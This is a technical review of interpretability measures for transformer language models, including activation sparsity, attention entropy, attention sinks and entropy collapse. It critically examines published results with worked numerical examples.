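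Developers can also deliberately make activations much sparser. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated models with ReLU instead of SiLU and added a small penalty on the average absolute activation. Without the penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer. With a mild penalty, it used fewer than 30, and its average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty. The fraction of zero activations is therefore a poor guide to ability, since models with 16% and 0.5% of their neurons active can perform about equally well.

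### How many near-zeros a model can do without

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) measures functional sparsity, the share of activations that a model can lose without becoming noticeably worse. It uses this measure because counting zeros doesn't work when almost no activations are exactly zero.

For each token, the researchers kept the entries of a vector with the largest absolute values until these made up a chosen fraction p of the summed absolute values, and set the rest to zero. With p = 0.95, the vector (4, −2, 0.05, 0) keeps its first two entries, which make up 6 of the total of 6.05, so the sparsity is 50%. The researchers lowered p step by step, using the same p in every layer, and measured accuracy on nine tasks. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original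 accuracy.

They did this separately for several vectors in the gated block. The table shows critical sparsity for the block's input, the gate and the neurons, which are the product of the two lists. The last column is for versions further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Input | Gate | Neurons | Neurons, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 29% | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 53% | 74% | 84% |
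| Llama 3.2 1B | 28% | 27% | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 28% | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42% | 17% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 40% | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54% | 40% | 66% | 69% |

Neurons tolerated the most removal, and larger models generally tolerated more than smaller ones. The trend is uneven in Qwen2.5, where the 3B model tolerated more than the 32B model. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute this to how the family's width and depth change with size.

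Instruction tuning did not affect the neurons' critical sparsity consistently across models. It raised critical sparsity in the larger Gemma and Llama models but lowered it in four of the six Qwen models. The largest drop was in the 3B Qwen model, from 71% to 60%.

Critical sparsity also varied from task to task. Models tended to tolerate more removal on tasks where their accuracy was high, though not consistently. At high sparsity, a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B did worse than the ordinary one on a knowledge test, partly because its answers became longer and ran into the length limit. Most of the nine tasks were multiple-choice, so a model could stay within 1% of its original score while becoming worse at predicting ordinary text.

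The way sparsity varies across layers differs between models. In T5, the first and last few layers were less sparse than the middle ones. In the penalised model that Cetin and colleagues examined, the first two layers were the sparsest, and the number of active neurons peaked in the first half of the layers. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the early and late layers were the sparsest in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in many masked tokens over several steps. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, average critical sparsity was fairly steady across layers, but some experts tolerated far more removal than others.

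Massive activations also distort this method's results. The gates in a few layers of Gemma 3 27B looked unusually sparse, and the researchers attribute this to massive activations. If one entry makes up nearly all of a vector's summed magnitude, a rule based on that sum keeps few other entries. Some entries can be so small by comparison that rounding drops them from the total.

Effective rank did not predict how much could be removed. The researchers computed singular-value effective rank from the same activations and divided it by the number of dimensions. The gate and the neurons had similar values, yet models tolerated much less removal from the gate. This can happen because the effect of zeroing small entries depends on the choice of axes, while rank does not. The normalised rank also fell as models got larger, but this is weaker evidence of growing redundancy than it seems, because the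 rank of a batch can't exceed its number of tokens, so dividing by more dimensions can lower the result by itself.

### Harder inputs and the last hidden state

Jin and colleagues used sparsity to compare inputs instead of models, and concluded that hidden states become sparser as a task becomes harder or less familiar. They measured the hidden state of the prompt's last token after the last layer, which the model uses to predict the first token of its answer. They asked the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, because the pattern was less stable when the models wrote it out.

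The main results come from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers made the task harder in four ways.

| What made the task harder | Material | Change in the last hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| More difficult mathematics | 500 problems at five levels, and 10,000 problems with difficulty scores from about 1 to 10 | top-10% energy rose with difficulty |
| More answer options | questions in 14 subjects with 10, 15 or 20 options | top-10% energy rose at each step on average |
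| A context that contradicts what the model knows | the same questions with a true or an altered statement | top-10% energy rose by about 0.05 |
| A longer context | reasoning questions with 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background | top-k energy rose in the final layers |

Other measures, including Hoyer sparsity, moved in the same direction. The conflict result also held in Llama 3.1 70B and larger Qwen models. The study's main strength is that its results are consistent across models and materials.

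On the five-level set, the correlations between sparsity and difficulty were above 0.89 in absolute value, which can make the link look stronger than it is for individual problems. These correlations appear to be computed from the averages of the five levels, and averaging removes most of the variation between problems. If the correlation across individual problems were only 0.25, averaging 100 problems at each level should raise it to about 0.93.

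Results for individual problems in the larger set fit this explanation.

| Model and layer | Correlation of difficulty with top-5% energy | With top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, last layer | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, last layer | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 8 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between problems, and one of 0.27 for about 7%. The researchers report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the 7B model, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small. The p-values therefore show that the link is real, but not that it is strong. Sparsity can separate large groups of easy and hard problems, but it is a poor guide to how hard any single problem is.

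The link was also weaker and less consistent in the middle layers, and it reversed at layer 8 of the 1.5B model. With longer contexts, the middle layers again changed little while the last ones diverged. The effect therefore occurs mostly in the state from which the model predicts its next token.

Jin and colleagues used the link to choose worked examples whose sparsity matched that of the question, and included them in the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B then solved 76.6% of the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.2% for an existing selection method. The gap is seven problems, which chance could easily produce.

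### Concentration during pretraining

To find out where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, and some facts followed from others by hidden rules. The test sets contained facts from the training data, facts that followed from long chains of rules, and facts that followed from short ones. Facts from short chains were the hardest because these chains often allowed several plausible answers.

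In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, training had two phases. Top-5% energy rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% over the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from near 10% to above 60%. The energy then fell back to 27.8% by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed around 75%. The researchers interpret this as selection followed by consolidation, in which the model first relies on a few strong coordinates and then spreads what it has learned over many. They think activations for unfamiliar inputs stay sparse because those inputs don't go through the second phase.

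The measurements are better evidence for the two phases than for this interpretation. Random Gaussian vectors have a top-5% energy of about 28%, so the model began and ended at the level expected by chance. It could answer almost nothing at the start, when its hidden states were as dense as at the end, so a dense hidden state alone doesn't show that a model has mastered its input.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar facts was also small, and did not widen in the second phase.

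| Training step | Facts from the training data | Long chains | Short chains (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 30.28% | 30.54% | 30.84% |
| 2,000 | 30.00% | 30.23% | 30.55% |
| 2,500 | 29.60% | 29.75% | 30.11% |

Top-5% energy fell by 0.68 points for the memorised facts and by 0.73 points for the hardest ones. If consolidation mainly benefited familiar inputs, it should have fallen faster for the memorised facts. In the smaller models, the groups of facts had no clear ordering, which the researchers attribute to the models' limited capacity.

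The paper also proves that a simplified model can go through two such phases, but the proof doesn't match the experiment well. In the proof, weight decay causes the first phase, but the paper's appendix lists the transformers as trained without weight decay. The proof also tracks the average absolute value of the coordinates, which falls whenever a vector gets shorter, even if its top-k energy stays the same.

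### Length, unfamiliarity or confidence

Differences in vector norm can't explain the main results, because top-k energy and Hoyer sparsity don't change when a vector is rescaled. Prompt length is harder to rule out, because extra answer options and longer backgrounds both lengthen the prompt by design, and harder mathematics problems may be longer too.

Wang and colleagues checked for this across their 24 benchmarks, using the fixed threshold in the lowest layers. Sparsity correlated with average prompt length (0.43), but adjusting for length barely changed the order of the benchmarks. The final token mattered more than length. The final token was less of a problem for Jin and colleagues, because the prompts in each of their comparisons ended with the same template or instruction.

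The contradictory contexts are the best evidence that length is not the only cause. Many of the altered statements differed from the true ones by a word or two (for example, one said that an equation relates "9" expressions instead of "two"), but top-5% energy still rose by about 0.06.

In another experiment, the researchers separated difficulty from unfamiliarity by asking Qwen2.5-1.5B simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and varying what came before each question.

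| Context before the question | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|
| A related true statement | 57% |
| An unrelated true statement | 58% |
| A related false statement | 60% |
| A single random word | 76% |

The single word had by far the largest effect, even though it shortened the prompt and can hardly have made the question much harder. The effect therefore looks more like a response to unusual input than to difficulty. The short prompt itself could also be a cause, because no other condition had so little text before the question. The paper's effective ranks for the same experiment, 0.60 to 0.68, can't come from its stated formula, which allows an average of at most about 0.5 at these energies. They probably use a different normalisation.

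Feed-forward neurons show almost the opposite pattern. Cetin and colleagues found that tokens that usually precede predictable text, such as "doesn" or fragments of web addresses, activated the fewest neurons. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many more, as did the first few tokens of a text, where the model has little context. So harder inputs may make the last hidden state sparser while activating more feed-forward neurons in the same model.

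The most plausible alternative explanation is the model's confidence in its next token. The last hidden state directly determines the next-token probabilities, so anything that lowers that confidence is likely to change this vector. Macocco and colleagues found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of most models favour common words. If a model defaults to common words when its confidence is low, those few coordinates could grow and raise top-k energy. This would also explain why the effect is clearest at the end of the network.

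The first token of an answer may not reflect the difficulty of the problem. A model solving an equation might begin with the result if the equation is easy, but with a word such as "To" if it is hard. The difference in sparsity could then come from the opening word. One could test whether sparsity contains information about difficulty beyond the output probabilities by comparing easy and hard questions for which the model predicts the same first token with equal confidence.

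## Attention entropy: how widely a head spreads its weight

Every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can attend to, and attention entropy measures how evenly it spreads that weight. Entropy also depends on the length of the text, the order in which researchers average, and how much weight the first token receives.

### From weights to a number of tokens

For the token at position i, which puts a weight of Aᵢⱼ on each available position j, the entropy is

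Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ

As with effective rank, the exponential of attention entropy is an effective count, here of attended tokens. Many researchers also divide the entropy by its maximum, ln Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of available positions, to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. The table gives all three measures for the attention weights from the four-token example.

| Attending token | Weights | Entropy (nats) | Effective tokens | Normalised entropy |
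|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| cat | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 1 |
| sat | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 0.58 |
| down | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 | 1 |

"Cat" and "down" have the same normalised entropy, although "down" attends to twice as many tokens. "The" can attend only to itself, so its entropy is 0 in every head.

Later tokens can attend to more positions, so their maximum entropy is higher. A head that always spreads its weight evenly has an entropy of 2.30 nats at the 10th token and 6.91 at the 1,000th. Its average entropy over all 1,000 tokens is 5.91. Dividing this average by the last token's maximum, ln 1,000, gives 0.86, even though the head is as diffuse as it can be. Dividing each token's entropy by its own maximum before averaging avoids this error.

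Normalising can also make a head's entropy depend on the length of the text. A head that always splits its weight evenly between ten tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.50 with 100 positions, 0.33 with 1,000 and 0.25 with 10,000. It seems to become more focused as the text grows, although it still attends to ten tokens.

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) measured attention entropy in four small models as they answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In all four, attention entropy was higher in the last fifth of the answer than in the first, by 0.28 to 0.72. Longer context alone could account for much of this rise, because the entropy of a head that spreads its weight evenly increases by 0.69 nats each time the visible text doubles. The entropy of the models' next-token probabilities rose in two models and fell in two.

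### Averaging heads too early

Suppose one head puts all its weight on "The" and another on "cat". Each has an entropy of 0. If we average their weights before computing entropy, we get 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats and an effective count of two tokens, although neither head divides its attention. With 32 heads that each attend only to a different token, the averaged weights have an effective count of 32.

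Entropy is concave, so the entropy of averaged attention weights is never lower than the average of their separate entropies. For this reason, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* against averaging attention over inputs before computing entropy. The same reasoning applies to averaging over heads.

The entropy of a layer's averaged attention weights exceeds the average entropy of its heads by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much the heads' weights differ from one another. The entropy of the averaged weights therefore describes how many tokens the heads draw on collectively, and it can be high even when each head is very selective.

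Papers differ in whether they compute entropy before or after averaging across heads. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, compute the entropy of each row of each head and then average the results. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, average the attention weights across a layer's heads first and then compute the entropy. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same by default.

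The average effective count across heads depends on whether we average the counts or the entropies. If one head attends to 1 token and another spreads its weight evenly over 100, their average count is 50.5, but averaging their entropies and then taking the exponential gives 10.

### Attention sinks

A head that can attend to 100 tokens might put a weight of 0.9 on the first and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 99. Its entropy is then 0.78 nats, an effective count of about 2.2 tokens. If we drop the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the effective count is 99.

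The entropy of such a head splits into two parts. With s as the weight on the first token,

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) × (entropy of the rescaled remainder)

At s = 0.9, the first two terms add up to 0.33 nats, and the remainder can add at most 0.46. The full entropy therefore ranges only from 0.33, when the head puts all its remaining weight on one other token, to 0.78, when it spreads that weight evenly over all 99. Reporting the first token's weight and the entropy of the remainder separately distinguishes these cases.

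Many heads have an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention despite carrying little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. Punctuation marks and other tokens with little meaning can also become sinks, as can background patches in image models.

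One measure of attention sinks is the sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.3. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) report it in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* and advise comparing texts of equal length, such as 64 tokens, because the rate tends to fall as texts get longer. The table shows their results for ordinary text, random tokens and a single repeated token.

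| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Attention sinks also appear in random text, so they don't depend on what the text means. When all tokens are the same, sinks vanish in three of the models because every position has the same hidden state, including the massive activation. GPT-2 keeps its sink because it adds a different vector to the embedding at each position, which makes the first token distinct.

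Sink mass is the average weight on the first token across all heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) leaves out the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1. Sink mass can be higher even when a smaller share of heads count as sink heads. If every head gives the first token a weight of 0.31, all of them count as sink heads and the sink mass is 31%. If half of the heads give it 0.9 and the rest 0.02, only half count, but the sink mass is 46%.

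A third rule in the survey adds up the attention each token receives and flags totals far above the average, for instance more than 1,000 times as large. Each row of weights sums to 1, so the average total is 1 and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens. For a single attention table, a threshold of 1,000 therefore can't detect a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

Low entropy doesn't identify a sink either. A head that always attends to the preceding token has zero entropy, but each token attends to a different position. A sink is a position that many tokens attend to, so finding one requires comparing rows of the attention table.

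### What sinks are for

According to the survey, a widely discussed explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. The head can then avoid changing the residual stream by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

As this account predicts, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so the dot products are still large. In effect, the first token adds a constant to the softmax denominator. When Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

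Gated attention lets a head scale its output down to zero, which provides another test of what causes sinks. Rizwan and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. A separate gate for each head cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest hidden-state value from about 1,053 to 94. With one gate shared across heads, the large values shrank but the first token still received 30.1% of attention on average. This suggests that massive activations are not the only cause of sinks, although deleting them in Llama 3 8B removed its sinks, as described earlier.

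Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce the effect of gating in their own models, which had only about 1 million parameters. But changing the training objective removed nearly all of the sink without changing the architecture. Gu and colleagues found that sinks in a small Llama-style model appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and that a lower learning rate delayed and weakened them.

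Some sinks carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that suppress a head's output from "broadcast" sinks, which send the same update to many tokens. Both appear as the same vertical stripe in a plot of the attention table. In DINOv2-G, an image model, the suppressing sinks were mostly in the early-to-middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Broadcast sinks were concentrated in deeper layers and had value vectors of ordinary length.

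Experiments tested the distinction between suppressing and broadcast sinks by changing the sinks while the model ran. Setting the value vectors of suppressing sinks to zero had little effect on the final representations, but giving these sinks ordinary values was disruptive. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change the result. The experiments used image models, in which every patch can attend to every other, so they don't show how common broadcast sinks are in language models.

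Even a sink with an empty value vector can be essential. In the 100-token example, if the model itself could no longer attend to the first token, softmax would rescale the other weights from a total of 0.1 to 1, and the head's almost negligible update would become ten times as large. This fits an early finding by Xiao and colleagues, cited by Rizwan and colleagues, that perplexity jumps by orders of magnitude when a model processing a long stream of text discards its first few tokens. Keeping four of them prevents the jump.

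Some new models have fewer attention tables to measure. The 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses softmax attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to Rizwan and colleagues. The other 69 carry information forward in a running state of fixed size, so attention entropy describes only about a quarter of the model's layers.

### Do models share a layer profile?

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a "universal three-phase progression" of attention entropy from the first layer to the last. They measured entropy at the last token of each prompt, using 100 prompts from each of 11 tasks, and averaged the normalised values across all heads in each layer. Entropy dropped sharply in the first layers, rose gradually and then declined in the middle layers, and rose again before a final decline.

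The pattern was stable across tasks ranging from short mathematics problems to documents of more than 3,000 tokens. But the evidence comes from only three small models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Individual heads had very similar entropies in the two Qwen models, which have the same number of layers and heads, but the Llama model showed a different pattern.

Other results from 2026 do not support a universal profile. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) singles out the layers shown in the table for each of three models.

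| Model | Shape of the profile | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | steady fall | 3.91 at layer 1, 0.79 at layer 23 |
| LLaMA-1B | W-shaped | 0.91 at layer 3, 2.25 at layer 8, 1.02 at layer 14 |
| GPT-2 | oscillating, diffuse at the end | 2.32 at layer 12 |

The LLaMA profile roughly matches the three phases, but the OPT and GPT-2 profiles do not. Normalisation can't explain the disagreement, because for a given token it divides every layer's entropy by the same number, which leaves the profile's shape unchanged. Differences in architecture might explain it, since OPT and GPT-2 are older designs that represent token positions differently from Llama and Qwen.

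The most consistent pattern is high entropy in the first layer. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* also finds the highest entropy there, at 2.79, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 in the most concentrated layers. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with about 570 million parameters and found that every head in the first layer kept a normalised entropy close to 1 throughout training, while entropy in the other layers generally fell. Differences between heads emerged early in the deep layers and more slowly in the shallow ones.

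Sinks make the rest of a profile hard to interpret, because a layer's entropy can rise when its heads put less weight on the first token or when they spread the remaining weight more widely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks are strong through much of the middle of a model and weaken near the end, so a late rise in entropy could come from the weakening sinks alone.

### Why entropy does not measure distance

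Entropy ignores the order of the weights, so low entropy does not necessarily mean that attention is local, or high entropy that it covers the whole text. A token that divides its attention equally between the two preceding tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, as does one that divides it equally between the preceding token and another 1,000 positions back.

Li, Wu and colleagues ran into this problem while studying reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They recorded attention at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B-Base as it solved mathematics problems. Within each answer, they compared the 20% of tokens with the lowest normalised entropy to the 20% with the highest, then repeated the comparison with other definitions of entropy.

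| Definition | Which tokens attended farther back? |
|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | low-entropy tokens, slightly |
| Raw entropy | high-entropy tokens, by a wide margin |
| Raw entropy, first 512 tokens of the answer | high-entropy tokens, by a smaller margin |
| Raw entropy of the 256 largest weights | little difference |

Under every definition, fewer positions accounted for a given share of attention for low-entropy tokens. This is expected, because entropy measures nearly the same thing. The relation between entropy and distance, however, reversed when raw entropy was replaced with normalised entropy.

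The reversal probably comes from position. Late tokens can have higher raw entropy and can also attend farther back, so raw entropy appears to rise with distance. Restricting the comparison to the first 512 tokens narrowed the gap, which fits this explanation. Normalising could overcorrect and produce the opposite ordering. If the number of attended tokens grows slowly with position, late tokens get low normalised scores but can still attend far back.

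Token position did not fully explain the study's results. Training on only the first fifth of each answer almost completely failed, and training on only the last fifth worked less well than using all tokens. Training on only the low-entropy tokens was stable and averaged 31.7% on four mathematics tests, compared with 34.4% for all tokens. Five of eight runs collapsed when trained on only the high-entropy tokens. Attention entropy was only weakly correlated with the model's uncertainty about its next token (−0.19 across about 98,000 tokens).

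Li, Wu and colleagues then kept all tokens but changed how much weight each one had in training. Emphasising low-entropy tokens early and high-entropy ones later raised the average score to 37.2%. The reverse schedule reached 36.9%, so the order made little difference to the average. They averaged the heads' attention weights before computing entropy, so some tokens may have high entropy even though each head focused narrowly, because the heads focused on different places.

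Sinks can also distort direct measurements of how attention varies with distance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* compared the attention that tokens give to positions 5 to 100 places back. In LLaMA-1B, attention was about 3.7 times as strong at a distance of 100 as at a distance of 5, but the token 100 places back was the first token of the text.

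### Entropy collapse during training

Zhai and colleagues observed entropy collapse, in which attention entropy falls to nearly zero, in models for images, speech and translation. It coincided with a training loss that fluctuated or diverged, meaning that it increased uncontrollably. Entropy collapse differs from rank collapse, in which tokens become alike, because the attention matrix can keep a high rank while each token attends to just one other.

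Attention becomes concentrated when the scores entering softmax, called logits, grow large. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, with an entropy of 0.58 nats. Multiplying both scores by ten reduces the second token's weight to about 0.00005 and the entropy to 0.0005 nats.

Zhai and colleagues proved how low the entropy can go. Let σ be the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices, multiplied by that of XXᵀ, where X contains the input vectors. In a text of T tokens without causal masking, the most concentrated row possible has one score that exceeds all the others by

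Δ = σ√(T / (T − 1))

With β = e^(−Δ), the entropy of any row is at least

ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + Δ(T − 1)β / (1 + (T − 1)β)

For 100 tokens, this gives:

| σ | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 99 |
| 5 | 2.48 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The limit hardly changes at first and then falls steeply, so moderate growth in the matrices can permit collapse. But this growth doesn't make collapse inevitable, because attention stays uniform at any value of σ if all the scores are equal.

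To test cause and effect, the researchers multiplied the attention scores of an image transformer by ten at different points in training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, entropy dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, although it ended with lower accuracy than an undisturbed model. Only the early intervention pushed the curvature of the loss past the point where the optimiser's steps overshoot.

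This is good evidence that larger scores can destabilise training, but weaker evidence that low entropy itself causes the instability, because multiplying the scores by ten also makes the attention weights more sensitive to small changes in the queries and keys.

Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) W

where σ(W) is the matrix's largest singular value and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The largest singular value of the new matrix is then simply γ. This doesn't cap the scores, since γ can grow, but it stops the largest singular value from rising rapidly as a side effect of many small changes across a big matrix.

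Standard training diverged for seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. With σReparam, all eight converged and averaged 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification test. The researchers also removed the normalisation before each block in the σReparam runs, so the comparison changes two things at once. A version without the learned γ reached only 69.8% in a related test, probably because fixing the largest singular value at 1 restricts what the model can learn.

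Later work shows that entropy can fall to near zero even when training is going well. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) reports this in a normal training run and distinguishes benign from malignant collapse. Both would set off an alarm based on entropy alone, but in malignant collapse a few directions dominate the product of the query and key matrices, while in benign collapse the product's singular values are fairly even.

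*QUEST* (2026) describes how growth in the lengths of query and key vectors can reinforce itself. A longer query vector sharpens a token's attention, and a longer key vector draws more attention to its own token. If attending to a token reduces the loss, training can lengthen both vectors, and growth in either one promotes growth in the other.

Most newer remedies control attention scores rather than entropy. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) reviews several, including QK normalisation, which normalises queries and keys before the dot product, and QK-clip, which shrinks the query and key weights when a score exceeds a threshold. The Kimi Team used QK-clip to train Kimi K2, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*. In a comparison on 400-million-parameter models, *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found that QK normalisation kept the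 largest scores lower and produced fewer large gradient spikes.

QK normalisation limits attention scores, but its learned gains can raise that limit. In a head with 128 dimensions, RMSNorm gives queries and keys a length of about 11.3, so after the usual scaling no score can exceed 11.3. But RMSNorm normally also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and doubling the gains for both queries and keys raises the limit fourfold. In *QK-Normed MLA*, the largest score grew slowly and then levelled off. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, reports that the gains kept growing while the loss stayed almost constant, and that the gradient rose only later. The gains were then removed from the model. Even without gains, scores can range from −11.3 to 11.3, which is wide enough for near-zero entropy, so QK normalisation does not guarantee broad attention.

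Stabilising attention can help outside language and vision. *TQL* (2026) trained transformers to estimate future rewards in reinforcement learning. QK normalisation and σReparam both produced higher entropy and better performance than a plain transformer, and the paper's own method performed better than either.

Unusually high entropy can also accompany failure. In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) split long contexts into pieces, had Llama 3.1 8B process each piece separately, and let the final part of the text attend to all of them. Splitting 16,000-token contexts into 16 pieces raised perplexity from 5.2 to 8.5 and lowered accuracy on artificial retrieval tasks from 97% to 2%. Entropy rose with perplexity (correlation about 0.95).

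Each piece had its own first token and therefore its own sink, a pattern that did not occur in the model's training. Giving all the pieces a shared opening lowered entropy and improved results, even when the opening was only line breaks. This doesn't prove that high entropy caused the worse results, because the shared opening also made the key vectors more like those in ordinary text.

### Is concentrated attention important?

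A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and another token a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. Multiplying weight by length gives 0.09 and 0.5, so the first token receives 90% of the attention but contributes only about 15% of the sum of these products. The products also don't measure whether later layers use the result.

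Researchers can test whether a head matters by removing it and seeing what changes. Gupta and colleagues did this with TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables from labelled examples. Their version has 18 layers, each with three heads for attention between columns. They gave it two artificial tasks: calculating a × b + c from three columns, and squaring the sum of 50 columns.

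Two heads can concentrate their attention about equally while the model depends on only one of them. In the first layer, two heads had normalised entropies of 0.22 and 0.22–0.24. On the three-column task, removing the second changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of removing any other head in any layer. Removing the first had almost no effect.

The study covers two artificial tasks and a model that doesn't process language, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that concentration doesn't guarantee importance. Gupta and colleagues also say a head must be selective to matter, but their results don't establish this. On the 50-column task, removing one of the least selective heads in a late layer still changed the predictions by 0.035 standard deviations.

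The same normalised entropy also represented a different spread of attention in each task, because the model groups columns into 4 blocks for the first task and 35 for the second. A value of 0.22 corresponds to about 1.4 effective blocks in the first task and 2.2 in the second.

Chen and colleagues argue that heads with high entropy are the important ones, which is almost the opposite of the usual view. They disabled small groups of heads in Qwen3-0.6B and measured performance on several tasks.

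| Heads disabled | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 32.0 | 50.5 |
| Four with high entropy | 5.0 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| Three with low entropy | 25.0 | 29.0 | 46.0 |
| Four random groups | 20.0–25.0 | 27.0–37.0 | 45.5–50.5 |

MATH-500 and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Disabling the four high-entropy heads has a large effect, but three of them are in the first layer and the other is in the second. Disabling heads that early could disrupt every later layer, whatever the heads' entropy.

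The random groups don't rule this out, because none contains more than one head from the first layer. One of them also includes a high-entropy head, although Chen and colleagues say they excluded those heads. A fairer test would disable low-entropy or average heads in the same two layers, if those layers have any.

The interpretation of attention entropy is unsettled. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* proposes two methods for picking a layer. One picks the layer with the highest attention entropy and treats broad attention as the useful signal. The other picks the layer with the lowest and treats narrow attention as a sign that the model relies on specific evidence.

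## How attention changes the rank of hidden states

Attention gives each token a weighted average of value vectors, which can make tokens more alike and lower the rank of the hidden states. Attention entropy is a poor guide to how much the rank falls, because it is computed separately for each row of the attention matrix, while rank depends on how much the rows differ from one another.

### Same entropy, different rank

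The four tokens in the earlier example have vectors (7, 3), (3, −1), (6, 0) and (4, 2). Suppose now that every token attends to all four. To keep the arithmetic simple, the value vectors are the hidden states themselves, and there is no residual (skip) connection.

| | Uniform attention | All attend to "The" | Each attends to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "The" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
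| Weights for "cat" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Weights for "sat" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Weights for "down" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Entropy of each row | 1.39 nats | 0 | 0 |
| New vectors | (5, 1) for every token | (7, 3) for every token | unchanged |
| Rank of the new vectors | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two tables have the highest and lowest possible entropy, yet both make all tokens identical. The last two have the same entropy but different ranks.

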